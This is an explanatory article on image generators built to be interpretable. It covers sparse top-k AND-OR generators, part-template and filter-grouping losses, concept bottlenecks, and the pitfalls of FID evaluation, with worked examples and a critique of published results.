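# Image generators that are interpretable by design

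## What it means for an image generator to be interpretable by design

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers or a written prompt into an image. In an ordinary generator, nobody chooses what each internal number means. Training adjusts the weights until the images look right, and the information that produces a nose or a window may be spread across hundreds of numbers. A generator is interpretable by design when its architecture or training loss gives its internal features a structure that a person can read, such as a filter that draws the nose in every face or a number that stands for "smiling". A concept is a part or property of an image that a person can name. An intervention is a manual change to an internal feature, made to see or control its effect on the image.

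Post-hoc analysis, by contrast, looks for meaning in a generator that was trained without any constraint to make it readable. GAN Dissection, one of the earliest such methods in Zhou's overview, *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (2022), matches a trained generator's filters against labelled regions of its images. The survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), which covers vision networks in general, also distinguishes post-hoc analysis from training readable networks, and treats the latter as harder.

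### From latent code to image

Generation usually starts from a latent code, a vector of perhaps a hundred or a few hundred random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. *Inducing Hierarchical Compositional Model by Sparsifying Generator Network* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the ordinary generator before modifying it. The first layer multiplies the code by matrices of learned weights to produce a small grid, for example 4 by 4 positions, with a vector at each position. Later layers enlarge the grid until it has one position for each pixel of the image (64 by 64 in the paper's experiments), with three numbers at each position for red, green and blue.

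Most of these layers are convolutions. A convolution computes the vector $V_i$ at position $i$ from the vectors $U_j$ at nearby positions of the previous layer:

$$V_i = \mathrm{act}\Big(\sum_{j} (W_j U_j + b)\Big)$$

The $W_j$ and $b$ are learned weights, and the activation function act is typically the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer uses the same weights at every position in the grid, so if it can draw an edge in one corner, it can draw it in any other.

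If the vectors in a layer have 512 entries, the layer has 512 filters, which some papers call units. Filter 7 computes entry 7 at every position, and the grid of values it produces for one image is its feature map. A feature map on an 8-by-8 grid holds 64 numbers, and laying it over the image shows where the filter was active. In a face that Xing and colleagues analyze this way, the eyes arise at two positions in the same row of such a grid.

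This arithmetic does not limit a filter to one role. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) point out in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* that networks encode a concept as a pattern over many neurons, while each neuron takes part in several concepts. They add that this spreading makes a network more robust, so suppressing it may reduce robustness. Most designers instead want disentanglement, where each part of the representation controls only one factor of the image.

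### The main families of generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image $x$ is a real photograph. In the original version, training changes $D$ to raise the following quantity and changes $G$ to lower it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

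The generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's output, which gives the direction to change each pixel so that the discriminator rates the image as more real. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways this training can fail. It may not converge, or it may end in "mode collapse", where the generator produces only a few prototypes and loses the variety of the real data.

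StyleGAN, the style-based generator that Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in 2019, is a GAN that uses the latent code at every layer. A small network first converts the code into an intermediate vector $w$. The image starts from a fixed, learned grid, and at each layer a linear map with an offset, $y = Aw + b$, turns $w$ into settings that rescale that layer's feature maps. Early layers therefore receive their own settings for coarse features such as pose, and late layers for fine ones such as colour. Zhou notes that, because the map has this form, shifting $w$ by $\alpha n$ changes the settings by $\alpha An$, whatever the starting value of $w$. The effect on the pixels can still differ between images, since the later layers are not linear.

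Variational autoencoders, or VAEs, also have two networks, but in sequence. An encoder maps a photograph to a mean and a spread for every entry of the latent code. A decoder, which is the generator, turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. The loss is the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction, plus a penalty when the code's distribution strays from a standard normal. The penalty makes it possible to generate new images later by drawing codes at random and decoding them. The weakness of VAEs is blur because, as Xing and colleagues explain, a squared error on pixels favours an average over all the places where a detail might plausibly be.

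A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a photograph $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to make $x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows, and the network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, subtracting a little of the predicted noise each time. The model has no short latent code with entries one could label, and each filter has a new feature map at every step, so it is harder than in a GAN to pose the question of what a feature stands for. All three works that *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) cites for the recent progress of image generation describe diffusion models.

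### Energy-based models and Langevin dynamics

Two of the GAN-era designs rely on a further kind of model, which scores inputs. An energy-based model, in the definition of *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), is a function that maps each input to a single number, its energy, with low values near the real data. Energies become probabilities through

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

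where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An image with energy 1 is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as an image with energy 3. Computing $Z$ would require a sum over all possible images, which nobody can carry out.

Langevin dynamics is a way to draw samples without $Z$. It starts from any point $z$ and repeats the update

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\,\nabla \log p(z) + \delta\,\varepsilon$$

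where $\delta$ is the step size, $\nabla \log p(z)$ is the gradient (the slope) of the log-probability at the current point, and $\varepsilon$ is noise drawn afresh from a standard normal at every step. The middle term moves the point uphill, towards higher probability. Since $\log p = -E - \log Z$ and $Z$ does not depend on the point, the constant vanishes from the derivative.

Take the energy $z^2/2$, which belongs to a standard normal distribution, with $\delta = 0.2$ and a start at $z = 2$. The gradient is $-2$, so the uphill term contributes $0.02 \times (-2) = -0.04$, and the next point is 1.96 plus 0.2 times a random draw. One step is mostly noise. Over hundreds of steps the small pulls add up, and the points visited spread out with mean 0 and variance 1.01. (The exact answer is 1; the excess comes from the finite step size.)

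Xing and colleagues use this update to find latent codes that could have produced a given training photograph. In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) use it to find codes whose feature maps an energy-based model scores as realistic. Their paper gives the rule with $p$ instead of $\log p$, which looks like a mistake, because the unknown constant would then stay in the update.

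### Where the structure can go

A designer can build interpretable structure into the latent code, the filters, the layout of the scene, a layer reserved for concepts, or the arithmetic of the layers. The latent code is the most obvious place because it is short and users already control it. EigenGAN, which Zhou mentions among the attempts to separate attributes, gives each layer of the generator its own small set of perpendicular directions along which the image can vary. This kind of structure captures whole attributes, such as age or expression, but doesn't show which filters produce them.

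Structuring the filters ties a feature to a place in the image. The idea comes from classifiers, where researchers added a loss that pushes each filter to respond to one part of an object and assigns the parts without human labels. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that those filters could only represent parts in ball-shaped areas, and extends the method to regions of other shapes. Li and colleagues apply the idea to generators.

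At the coarser level of layout, a generator can produce the background, an object's shape and its surface separately, as FineGAN does according to Li and colleagues. It can instead place regions for a bed and a window before it renders either.

The neurons in a concept layer are assigned named concepts before training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do this for classifiers by resizing one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and adding a loss that aligns each neuron with human annotations. Someone has to supply those annotations for the training images, whereas unlabelled filters don't need them.

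Lastly, a designer can change what a layer computes. Xing and colleagues keep only the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero, so that each image depends on few enough features for a person to trace.

### The case for design and the reply to it

The main argument for building interpretable structure into a generator is that a post-hoc explanation may describe something the model does not use. An analyst can train a small probe to read "smiling" off a hidden layer with high accuracy, but the generator may still draw the mouth from other numbers. Koh and colleagues give an example from classification. If a network predicts the concepts and the final answer separately from the same hidden layer, changing a predicted concept does not affect the answer. A concept bottleneck instead computes the answer from the concepts alone, so it uses the changed value.

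A post-hoc method can also fail to find a concept because the model never learned it. Koh and colleagues compared bottleneck models with linear probes on ordinary networks. For ten clinical features of knee x-rays, such as bone spurs, the bottlenecks had an error of about 0.53 to 0.54 and the probes 0.68. For 112 attributes of birds, the error rates were about 3% for the bottlenecks and about 9% for the probes. These models are classifiers with labelled concepts, so the result applies to generators only by analogy.

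Post-hoc analysis can partly establish what a generator uses by intervening on it. GAN Dissection, for example, turns filters up or down and checks whether a tree or a lamp appears or disappears. This tests whether the generator uses those filters to produce the object, which a probe cannot do.

Designers worry more about the reply that a built-in feature may not match its label. Koh and colleagues concede that when a model predicts concepts poorly, its "concepts" need not match the true ones and interventions on them need not make sense. High accuracy doesn't rule out a mismatch, because the test images may contain the same accidental correlations as the training images. If most of the smiling people in a set of photographs also wear make-up, for example, a neuron trained on the label "smiling" could respond to the make-up and still pass the test. When the designer uses no labels, as with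 the filters of Li and colleagues, a person still has to look at the feature maps after training and decide what each filter draws. This is post-hoc analysis, although the network's design makes it easier.

So the label needs testing in both cases, because design can guarantee that a feature is part of the computation that produces the image, but not that the feature means what it is labeled as meaning.

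Esser and colleagues argue that changing an architecture to make it interpretable always reduces performance. They propose leaving the network unchanged and attaching a second, invertible network that translates the hidden representation into separate factors and back again without loss. The original network's performance therefore cannot suffer, but part of the representation is not assigned to any named factor. When they applied the method to an autoencoder for coloured digits with 64 hidden numbers, it assigned 12 to the digit, 19 to the colour and the remaining 33 to a leftover factor.

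"Always" seems too strong given Koh and colleagues' results. Their best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than the standard network when grading x-rays (0.418 against 0.441) but a somewhat higher one when identifying birds (19.9% against 17.5%). For generators, the corresponding question is about image quality, which is harder to measure because there is no single correct image to compare with.

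### Measuring image quality

The usual yardstick is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced. They pass the training photographs and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and record the outputs of its last pooling layer. They summarise each set by its mean vector and covariance matrix, $(m_r, C_r)$ for the real images and $(m_g, C_g)$ for the generated ones, and compute

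$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the squared Fréchet distance between two normal distributions, and a lower value is better. With a single feature it reduces to $(m_r - m_g)^2 + (s_r - s_g)^2$, where $s$ is a standard deviation. For means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 2, the result is $1 + 1 = 2$.

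FIDs from different datasets are hard to compare because each score depends on the reference photographs as well as the generated images. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, Heusel and colleagues report best scores of 12.5 on celebrity faces and 57.5 on bedrooms. The difference between these scores is not a reliable measure of how much worse the network had learned bedrooms. Lee and Pak find that the dependence on the reference set persists with features from a different network and with a different distance, so the Inception network is not the only cause.

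Resolution affects the FID because Inception takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so every evaluation stretches smaller images and shrinks larger ones. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the common PyTorch and TensorFlow implementations leave jagged artefacts when they shrink images, and that the two give different results. Saving the generated images as JPEGs can also improve the FID when the training photographs are JPEGs. A generator of 64-pixel images has an easier target, since the photographs it has to match have also lost their fine detail.

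FID has a bias that depends on the number of generated images. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that an FID computed from $N$ images exceeds the true value by roughly $K/N$, and that $K$ differs between generators. Chong and Forsyth trained two DCGANs of identical architecture, and which one had the better score depended on $N$. Some papers use 10,000 images and others 50,000, but agreeing on one number would not fully solve the problem. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a constructed case with 2,048 features in which FIDs computed from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order.

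Extrapolation removes most of the bias. The simplest variant doubles the FID computed on two thirds of the images and subtracts the FID computed on the remaining third. The bias terms cancel, since $2 \cdot 3K/(2N) - 3K/N = 0$.

At low values, FID no longer tracks what people see. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) observes that the best generators now achieve better FID than real validation photographs, yet their images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones. *FeaTok* (2026) cites an experiment in which further training directly on Inception features cut a generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81 without yielding the best samples. FID also works poorly on faces, the most common test subject for interpretable generators. According to the literature reviewed in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), Inception's ImageNet features are poorly suited to faces, and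 FID rates diffusion models on the face dataset FFHQ less favourably than human viewers do.

The fairest way to test how much readable structure lowers image quality is to compare the interpretable generator with the same generator without that structure, using the same training photographs, resolution, scoring code and number of images. Even then, a small gap may only reflect the difference between two values of $K$.

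## Keeping only the strongest activations: the AND-OR generator of Xing and colleagues

The generator that Xing and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020 keeps only the strongest activations (the individual numbers in the feature maps) in most layers and sets the rest to zero, so each remaining activation has to account for more of the image. The design combines two older ideas, sparse coding and image grammars. *Towards Interpretable Image Synthesis by Learning Sparsely Connected AND-OR Networks* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the paper, gives the fullest account of the grammar. Xing, Zhu and Wu (2019) had already tried the approach on a smaller network in *Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network*.

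### Sparse coding and image grammars

Sparse coding describes a signal as a sum of a few items from a large stock. Ganz and Elad (2021), in *Improved Image Generation via Sparsity*, give the usual form:

$$x = D\,\Gamma$$

Here $x$ is a signal of $N$ numbers, the dictionary $D$ is a matrix whose $M$ columns are called atoms, and $\Gamma$ is a vector of weights, few of them non-zero. $M$ may exceed $N$. Many combinations of atoms then produce the same signal, and sparse coding looks for the one that uses the fewest atoms. For example, a greyscale patch of 8 by 8 pixels has $N = 64$. If the dictionary holds 200 atoms and the patch needs five of them, a person can describe the patch by naming those five and their weights.

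In the 1990s Olshausen and Field learned such a dictionary from patches of natural photographs. Xing, Zhu and Wu recount that the atoms resembled Gabor wavelets, which are short striped patterns with a particular orientation. Neurons in the primary visual cortex also respond to such patterns. Later researchers stacked several sparse layers, but they usually had to train one layer at a time, on grey or edge-filtered images.

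Sparse coding is better at reconstructing images than at inventing them. To invent one, a program has to choose which atoms to use before it can choose their weights. The common "spike and slab" model makes this choice with an independent coin toss for each atom, so it has no way to know that a left eye usually comes with a right eye. Xing, Zhu and Wu write that it can hardly generate realistic images. They leave the latent code as an ordinary vector of normal random numbers and let the network compute which activations survive, so the choices can depend on one another. (*Learning Sparse Latent Representations for Generator Model* (2022) later returned to the spike-and-slab idea, with a neural generator and a sparse latent code.)

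An image grammar describes pictures roughly as a grammar describes sentences. Xing, Zhu and Wu take theirs from Zhu and Mumford's 2007 work. An AND node combines parts, such as the eyes, nose and mouth of a face. An OR node represents a choice between alternatives, such as an open or closed mouth. Choosing one branch at every OR node gives one image. A grammar with four facial parts and ten versions of each can produce 10,000 faces from 40 drawings. The full hierarchy runs from scenes through objects, parts and subparts down to primitives such as edges.

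Other models build in the hierarchy explicitly. *Generative Hierarchical Learning of Sparse FRAME Models* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2017) divides a template into parts that can shift, rotate and change size. RICH, the model in *Hierarchical Decomposition and Generation of Scenes with Compositional Objects*, has a tree of objects and parts among its latent variables. The AND-OR generator is a standard convolutional generator with an extra rule. Its tree is an interpretation of the activations that the rule leaves, rather than a part of the model.

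### The generator layer by layer

The latent code has 100 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, turns it into a 4-by-4 grid with 3,200 channels. The generator keeps only the eight largest values at each of the 16 positions, which is 128 of the 51,200 activations, or one in 400.

The network then doubles the grid's width and height four times, each time copying every value into a two-by-two block and applying two convolutions. At the first three of these sizes, the rule instead applies to each filter's feature map separately, keeping the quarter of the positions with the largest values.

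| Grid | Filters | What the rule keeps | Activations left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 3,200 | 8 filters at each position | 128 of 51,200 |
| 8 × 8 | 512 | 16 positions for each filter | 8,192 of 32,768 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 64 positions for each filter | 16,384 of 65,536 |
| 32 × 32 | 128 | 256 positions for each filter | 32,768 of 131,072 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | everything | 262,144 of 262,144 |

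A last convolution converts the 64 channels into red, green and blue. The numbers in the right-hand column are upper limits because the ReLU may already have set some values to zero.

The sparsity is therefore extreme in one layer and moderate in the rest. With patience, a person could inspect 128 activations, but not 8,192. The rule also applies only after the second convolution of each pair, so the path from one sparse layer to the next passes through a layer that keeps every positive value.

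On the 4-by-4 grid, the network keeps eight filters at each position, so the filters compete and those that lose are set to zero there. This is close to the choice at an OR node. On the finer grids, the network keeps 16 positions for each filter, so the filters do not compete. A filter that draws hats, for example, keeps its 16 largest values even in a face without a hat, unless the ReLU has removed them. The early version of the paper describes each position in these layers as a choice of $k$ filters out of $d$, but in the network that Xing and colleagues trained, $k$ is the number of positions kept for each filter. On the 8-by-8 grid, a position can keep 128 of its 512 filters on average, so the choice is looser than at an OR node.

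The phrase "sparsely connected" in the early title can also mislead, because the rule makes the activations sparse but leaves the weights dense. The fully connected layer still has 5.12 million weights (100 × 51,200), the convolution from 512 to 256 filters has about 1.18 million, and training removes none of them. The connections that carry a signal vary with the latent code, so one can trace how a particular image arose, but there is no small, fixed set of connections that one could read as the grammar of faces.

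### Reading the activations as a tree

Xing and colleagues put an OR node at the root, whose branches are the possible latent codes. Each code leads to an AND node for the whole object, which is made up of whatever appears at the 16 positions of the first grid. Each position is another OR node, whose branches are the possible sets of eight filters. The pattern repeats on the finer grids, where the size of the convolution determines how many neighbouring positions a part can influence.

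There are about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose eight filters from 3,200, far more branches than a written grammar could hold. The trained network surely uses a tiny fraction of these, but it comes with no list of them, and the published trees show only a selection of filters at a few positions.

To see what one activation draws, one sets the others in its layer to zero and runs the rest of the network. Xing, Zhu and Wu call the result a basis function and explain why the basis functions add up to the image. The ReLU and the top-$k$ rule act as switches: for a given latent code, each lets a value through or replaces it with zero. Once one has recorded the positions of all the switches, only multiplication and addition remain, up to the final tanh that limits the colour values. The image is then

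$$Y = \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j B_j\Big)$$

where $s_j$ is the value of the $j$-th surviving activation in the chosen layer and $B_j$ is its basis function. (The constants $b$ in each layer belong to no particular activation, so the formula divides them equally among the survivors.)

This resembles sparse coding, except that $B_j$ depends on the switches and therefore on the latent code, whereas the atoms of a dictionary are the same for every image. For example, suppose a later activation equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ and $a = 3$. Then $a$ contributes 6 when $b = 1$, because the switch is open, but nothing when $b = 7$, because the switch is closed. The basis functions are the filters' own weights only in the last layer, where no switches follow.

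Generators without sparsity also produce images that can be written as this kind of sum, because any network of convolutions and ReLUs is linear once we fix which ReLUs are active. The top-$k$ rule reduces the number of terms, in the hope that each remaining term looks like something recognizable.

Many of the filters in the published pictures draw recognisable parts of objects. Xing, Zhu and Wu trained a network with two convolutional layers on 5,000 face photographs from CelebA. At that stage the rule kept the $K$ largest values in a whole layer, regardless of position. The lower filters drew eyes, noses, mouths, chins and the folds between nose and mouth, and the upper ones began to combine these into faces. In the larger generator, the alternatives that Xing and colleagues show for an eye's position are all eyes. The trees for clothing show heads, bodies and arms, and those for cars show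 windows, headlights and tyres. The lowest sparse layer contains stripes and blobs on every dataset, much like the atoms of classical sparse coding.

Xing and colleagues chose these names after training, for pictures they had selected. The parts are also tied to places on the grid, which suits faces photographed from the front, where the eyes are nearly always in the same cells, better than bedrooms, where a window can be anywhere.

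### Training without an encoder

A GAN never finds out which latent code belongs to a given photograph. Xing and colleagues do need to know, because they train their generator partly by reconstruction. Instead of adding an encoder, they search for each photograph's code with Langevin dynamics, the noisy uphill walk described earlier. The quantity to climb is

$$\log p(Y, Z) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Y - g(Z)\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\lVert Z\rVert^2 + C$$

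where $Y$ is the photograph, $Z$ the code, $g$ the generator and $C$ a constant. The first term rewards a code whose image matches the photograph. The second keeps the code within the range that random draws will later cover. The constant $\sigma$ sets the balance between them.

A one-pixel example shows how a smaller $\sigma$ makes the reconstruction more accurate but the code less typical. Let $Y = 3$ and $g(Z) = 2Z$. With $\sigma = 1$, the best code is 1.2 and the reconstruction is 2.4. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the best code is about 1.496 and the reconstruction is about 2.99.

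Squared error tends to produce blurry images, so Xing and colleagues also use a critic, an energy-based model that scores how real whole images look. Training the critic exactly would require samples from its own distribution, which take a lot of computation to draw, so they use the generator's images instead. In practice the critic plays much the same role as the discriminator of a GAN.

One round of training has three steps. First, the generator makes images from random codes, and the critic's weights change to give these images higher energy than real photographs. Langevin dynamics then improves the stored code of each photograph, starting from the previous round's result. Finally, the generator's weights change, both to reproduce the photographs from their codes and to lower the energy of the randomly generated images. Each Langevin step needs a backward pass through the generator, so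 finding the codes this way takes considerably more computation than one pass through an encoder would.

The top-$k$ rule complicates learning because an activation set to zero receives no gradient in that round. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) later tested the per-filter form of the rule in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*. They found that networks still learn, and that the surviving positions shift smoothly during training until they form connected regions. They suspect that two positions both keep surviving only if the loss pushes them in the same direction, which is more likely when both belong to the same part of an object.

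### Results at 64 by 64 pixels

Xing and colleagues compared their generator with seven others on faces, clothing, cars and bedrooms. WGAN, a GAN whose loss measures how far the generated images would have to move to match the real ones, came second on all four. To compute the FID, they generated as many images as the training set contained.

| Dataset | DCGAN | WGAN | AND-OR generator | Gain over WGAN | Gain as printed |
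|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 19.28 | 18.85 | 16.62 | 2.23 | 2.32 |
| Human fashion | 10.82 | 10.19 | 8.65 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| Stanford cars | 33.58 | 31.62 | 28.36 | 3.26 | 2.26 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 36.26 | 33.81 | 29.70 | 4.11 | 4.11 |

Three of the four gains the paper reports do not match its own scores. The errors look like slips and do not change the ranking.

Nothing in these results suggests that sparsity helps more with complicated scenes. Xing and colleagues point out that the absolute gain is smallest for clothing, whose images are clean, and largest for bedrooms, whose images are complex. As a share of WGAN's score, however, the gain is largest for clothing (15%) and between 10% and 12% for the other three.

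Reconstruction errors were also the lowest in the comparison. Per pixel, the mean squared error on faces was 0.011, against 0.016 for a VAE. On bedrooms it was 0.097, against 0.127 for ALICE, a GAN that learns an encoder as well. I would expect some advantage here whatever the generator's design,

 since Langevin dynamics works directly on the reconstruction error of each image, while the VAE and ALICE compute a code in a single pass.

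### Did sparsity improve the images?

Xing and colleagues conclude that performance and interpretability can improve jointly. Their FID table cannot establish this, because it has no entry for the same generator without the top-$k$ rule. The AND-OR generator differs from WGAN in its critic, reconstruction term, search for codes and sparsity, and any of these could account for a difference of two to four points of FID. They did train a generator with the energy-based critic and no sparsity, and they show its basis functions, which have no recognizable form, but they do not report its FID.

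The competitors were also weak for 2020. Xing and colleagues cite BigGAN and StyleGAN, by then the leading GANs, but don't compare their model with either. The gap was large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Ganz and Elad give scores of 37.7 for DCGAN, 30.1 for an improved WGAN and 8.2 for BigGAN, though BigGAN also uses class labels, so better design doesn't account for the whole difference. Beating WGAN is therefore weak evidence about whether the best generators of the day could have worked well under the same constraint.

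Ganz and Elad do not cite the AND-OR generator, but they ran the kind of comparison that it lacks. In their view, the early layers of a generator turn the latent code into a sparse vector $\Gamma$, and the last layer multiplies $\Gamma$ by a dictionary of small patches. Ordinary training produces some sparsity, as *Forward Super-Resolution* (2021) reports for several generators, but Ganz and Elad found that it did not make $\Gamma$ sparse enough to fit this description. They therefore enforced sparsity in four ways, one of which limits the number of active filters at each position, as Xing and colleagues do on their 4-by-4 grid.

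They applied all four variants to nine GANs on CIFAR-10, and the FID fell in 32 of the 36 cases. With the best variant for each GAN, DCGAN improved from 37.7 to 32.3, BigGAN from 8.2 to 7.5, and SAGAN, the least affected, from 18.4 to 18.1. Picking the best of four slightly overstates the improvement, and the table has no error bars. With only a tenth of the training images, the limit per position made BigGAN worse (42.5 against 38.3), while a limit on the total number of active values made it better (35.7).

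Li, Li and colleagues, who cite Xing and colleagues, tested the other form of the rule, in which each filter keeps only its strongest positions. They added it to one layer of FastGAN, a GAN for small datasets, and trained on 100 photographs of one class at a time. Keeping 5% of the positions lowered the FID from 49.0 to 38.7 for jeeps, from 46.2 to 38.2 for fish and from 46.1 to 40.2 for trains. Keeping 15% lowered it from 67.2 to 60.9 for tables. A hundred photographs are very few for estimating an FID, but a second measure, the Kernel Inception Distance, also improved in all four classes, and the gains were much larger than the variation between three runs.

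These experiments make it fairly likely that the top-$k$ rule did not harm the AND-OR generator's images and may have improved them. Limiting activations can act as regularisation, which stops a network from fitting accidents of the training set. This would explain the large gains with 100 photographs. Ganz and Elad display the learned patches, and Li, Li and colleagues show that surviving regions come to coincide with parts, but neither group measured whether the filters of the better-scoring generators were easier for a person to read.

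The right amount of sparsity is also uncertain. According to Li, Li and colleagues, the share of positions kept directly determines the size of the parts, and results can vary drastically with the type of image and the layer. They kept 5% to 15% of positions, whereas Xing and colleagues kept 25% and used the same settings for faces, clothing, cars and bedrooms. Work on sparse autoencoders, which apply a top-$k$ rule to a finished network, as in *TIDE* (2025), suggests a middle range of sparsity. In a test on 100 images of pandas, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) found that the regions belonging to the surviving features covered 26% of the image with $k = 4$, 48% with $k = 10$ and 37% with $k = 100$. The regions also overlapped most at $k = 100$. The scores varied widely between images, so only the rough pattern is reliable.

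### What the template-matching score measures

For interpretability, unlike image quality, Xing and colleagues did compare generators with and without the rule. They took the basis functions from the 8-by-8 layer and measured how closely these resembled pieces of the training photographs. The measure is normalised cross-correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

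where $t_i$ are the pixels of the basis function, $p_i$ those of a patch of the photograph, and the bars denote averages. The result is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated patterns. Differences in brightness and contrast do not count: the pixel values 1, 2, 3 match 10, 20, 30 perfectly.

The average score for faces was 0.83 with sparsity and 0.33 without it. The scores were 0.81 and 0.29 for clothing, 0.76 and 0.31 for cars, and 0.72 and 0.23 for bedrooms. These large differences agree with the published pictures. The measure ignores contrast, so single activations in a dense generator must score lower because the patterns they draw look less like pieces of a photograph, not merely because the patterns are faint.

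Likeness to a patch is still a narrow measure of interpretability. A filter that drew an eye in one image and a mouth in the next would score well both times, even though no single label would describe it. A smooth pattern, light on one side and dark on the other, can match many patches without representing a part of anything. A filter that reliably made a face look older might score badly, since age doesn't look like a patch. The score has not been checked against human judgments of what is readable.

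The score also doesn't measure whether the activations can be used to control the image. One could test this by changing the activation at an eye's position and checking whether only the eye changes, but Xing and colleagues report no such experiment. The basis functions are better evidence than a probe would be, because they come from running the generator. But subtracting a basis function from the image doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing its activation. In later layers, other values may replace those that have dropped out of the top quarter, which changes the image in ways that the basis function does not include.

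Li and colleagues, who published their interpretable GAN two years later, wrote that they knew of no specific method that directly guarantees meaningful filters in a generator's intermediate layer. The top-$k$ rule doesn't directly guarantee them either, because it limits how many activations the generator keeps, and nothing in the loss requires a filter to draw the same part in every image.

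## Assigning filters to object parts: the interpretable GAN of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues add a loss, missing from the top-$k$ rule, that rewards a filter for drawing the same part in every image. They take an ordinary trained GAN, choose one layer of its generator, and continue training until groups of filters in that layer correspond to parts of a face such as the mouth, nose or hair, without using part labels in the training images. The idea comes from two earlier image classifiers, and Quanshi Zhang worked on all three projects.

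### From one part per filter to groups of filters

In an ordinary classifier, a single filter may respond both to a cat's head and to its legs. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained classifiers in which each filter of the top layers responds to one part of one kind of animal. They compare each filter's feature map with a set of templates, which are idealised feature maps. For a map of $n$ by $n$ positions there are $n^2$ positive templates, one for each place where the part might be. The template centred on position $\mu$ has the value

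$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\Big(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert (i,j) - \mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\Big)$$

at position $(i,j)$. Here $\tau$ is a small positive constant, $\beta$ is 4, and the double bars count the horizontal and vertical steps from $(i,j)$ to $\mu$. On an 8-by-8 map the value is $\tau$ at the centre, half of that one step away, zero at two steps, and $-\tau$ from four steps onwards. One more template equals $-\tau$ everywhere and is meant for images of other animals.

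The loss is the negative of the mutual information between feature maps and templates, so it is low when each map clearly fits only one template. If a filter responds to both the head and the legs, its map fits no template well, so training pushes the filter towards one of the two.

Zhang and colleagues tested the result on photographs of six kinds of animal with hand-drawn outlines of the parts. They counted a match when a filter's active region and a part shared more than a fifth of their combined area. In VGG-16, a standard classifier, the average filter matched its best-matching part in 49.5% of the images before the change and 77.0% after it. Networks recognising one kind of animal lost between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Those distinguishing several kinds gained between 0.5 and 8.0 points, perhaps because clearer filters early in training made later learning easier.

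The templates restrict what a filter can represent, because their values fall off equally in every direction. They suit a compact part such as a head, and most of the filters ended up representing heads. A classifier can recognise a cat by its head alone, but a generator also has to draw the rest of the image, including hair and background, which have no fixed outline.

*Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* drops the templates and compares the filters with one another. Networks tend to use several filters for the same part, so the method divides a layer's filters into $K$ groups and trains each group to respond to one part or region. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps across all training images, plus one so that it is never negative. The loss is

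$$-\Big(\frac{w_1}{a_1} + \frac{w_2}{a_2} + \dots + \frac{w_K}{a_K}\Big)$$

where $w_k$ adds up the similarities between the filters within group $k$, and $a_k$ adds up those between the group's filters and every filter in the layer. Each fraction is therefore the share of a group's total similarity that lies within the group. Training alternates between changing the network's weights and regrouping the filters with spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing items into groups by their pairwise similarity. Nothing in the formula prescribes a shape, so a group can settle on the sky.

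The compositional classifier also came with a measure of how consistent a filter is. It is the entropy of the shares of the filter's active area that fall on the head, the torso, the background and so on. A filter that is active only on heads scores 0, and one that divides its activity equally between heads and torsos scores 0.69. Filters in ordinary classifiers were about as inconsistent as feature maps shuffled at random between images, whereas those in the compositional networks were much more consistent. The accuracy of the compositional networks ranged from 0.5 points above that of ordinary networks to 2.2 points below.

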